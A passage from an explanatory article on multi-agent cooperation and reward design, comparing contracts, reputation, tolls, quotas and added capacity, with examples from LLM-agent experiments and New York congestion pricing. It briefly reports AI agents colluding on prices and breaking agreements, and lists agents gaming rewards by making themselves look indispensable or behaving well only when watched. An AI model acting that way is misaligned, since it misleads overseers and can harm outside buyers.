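In theory, all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, though the simpler reputation system does so only under a weaker definition of equilibrium. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so none of the mechanisms guarantees cooperation. The reputation systems did worst, and extra information about past partners seemed to make them less effective. The models even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

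The contracts shared the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o scored 0.45 and Claude 0.56. Payments between players can't create points, so anything a player scored above the full-cooperation level came out of another player's score.

The experiment enforced every contract automatically, which is much harder to do between real companies. None of the games included a resource that shrinks with use. The researchers repeated each combination of players only three times, so the averages are more reliable than any single match. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that cooperation between agents can harm outsiders. For example, the vending-machine agents broke their price agreements within days, but an enforceable contract could have kept prices high for buyers.

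### Is the new reward just another proxy?

Each of these remedies replaces one measure with another that agents can exploit, which is the main objection to them.

| Remedy | What somebody must know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | The group's result | The result leaves out something important |
| Difference reward | The result without the agent | An agent makes others depend on it, so that it looks indispensable |
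| Toll | The harm done by one more unit | Users hide their use or move to a resource with no toll |
| Quota | The best total and what each user takes | Boats throw less valuable fish overboard to save quota |
| Sanctions | Who broke the rule | Monitors look away or punish rivals |
| Reputation score | Past behaviour | Users behave well only when watched, or start again under a new name |
| Contract | What each party did | The parties pass the cost to outsiders |

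New York charges vehicles for entering its congestion zone, but the city also cares about traffic, delay and pollution. Entries fell by 11 per cent, while the MTA reports that the distance driven inside the zone fell by 7.1 per cent. The fall in entries therefore overstates the fall in driving, though this doesn't prove that anyone gamed the charge.

A city that judged the scheme only by vehicle entries could easily claim an improvement in air quality that may not have happened. The MTA cites a Cornell University study that found a 22 per cent fall in fine-particle pollution in the zone. But Cook and colleagues found little effect, and a city report found that virtually none of the changes in measured pollution after a year were statistically significant, according to Spangler (2026), in *After 1 year, congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air quality*.

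Drivers might also move to places without a charge. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) advises cities to expect extra traffic on nearby crossings that have no toll. It estimates that traffic inside the zone fell by 40 per cent, but this estimate is too imprecise to be a good guide to the size of the effect. Cook and colleagues found that traffic sped up on roads outside the zone, which suggests that the benefit of fewer cars heading towards the zone outweighed any diversion.

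An imperfect toll can still be much better than none, as the table shows for the three agents in the 12 − *X* game.

| Toll | Total use | Total value | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 27 | 0% |
| 4, but agents hide half their use | 7.5 | 33.75 | 75% |
| 3 (too low) | 6.75 | 35.4 | 94% |
| 4, paid in full | 6 | 36 | 100% |
| 5 (too high) | 5.25 | 35.4 | 94% |

The toll can be somewhat off without doing much harm because total value changes little near its peak. In this example, hiding use also costs nothing and harms nobody else. If boats avoided the toll by moving to a smaller lake that could not recover from heavy fishing, the toll could do more harm than good. The objection is most serious when the easiest way to avoid a rule is worse than the behaviour the rule was meant to stop.

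Team and difference rewards can remove the conflict between agents, but they can't correct an incomplete measure of the group's result. If the depot counts only deliveries, robots with perfect difference rewards will cooperate to deliver more parcels and may damage them in the process. The operator still has to update the reward or protect what it leaves out.

### When more capacity is the simpler answer

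Sometimes the operator can remove the scarcity without changing the rewards. If a third charger lets the waiting robot charge immediately, the fleet gains one delivery instead of losing two. The charger is worth buying if it costs less per day than three deliveries earn. The operator needs to know how many robots try to charge at once, but doesn't have to calculate each robot's effect on the others.

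In the energy experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, all three models ran the reserve down when the households needed 20 per cent more than its fastest refill rate. Raising that rate by only a fifth, enough to match the need, kept the average reserve at least half full with the same models and instructions.

This works when users want a limited amount and their number stays roughly the same. In the 12 − *X* game, agents that can use at most 2 units each need no toll, but agents without such a limit always want more. If the resource became twice as productive, so that each unit earned 24 − *X*, three agents would use 18 units when 12 would be best. They would earn four times as much as before, but still a quarter less than the best possible total. If anyone could join, as in Gordon's fishery, newcomers would keep arriving until the surplus was gone.

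Extra capacity therefore works well for a depot with a fixed fleet and a predictable timetable. It works poorly for a public queue where any program can send unlimited requests for free, because the extra places will attract more requests. The operator of such a queue would do better to charge for requests or limit the number per user, and then add capacity if waits are still too long.
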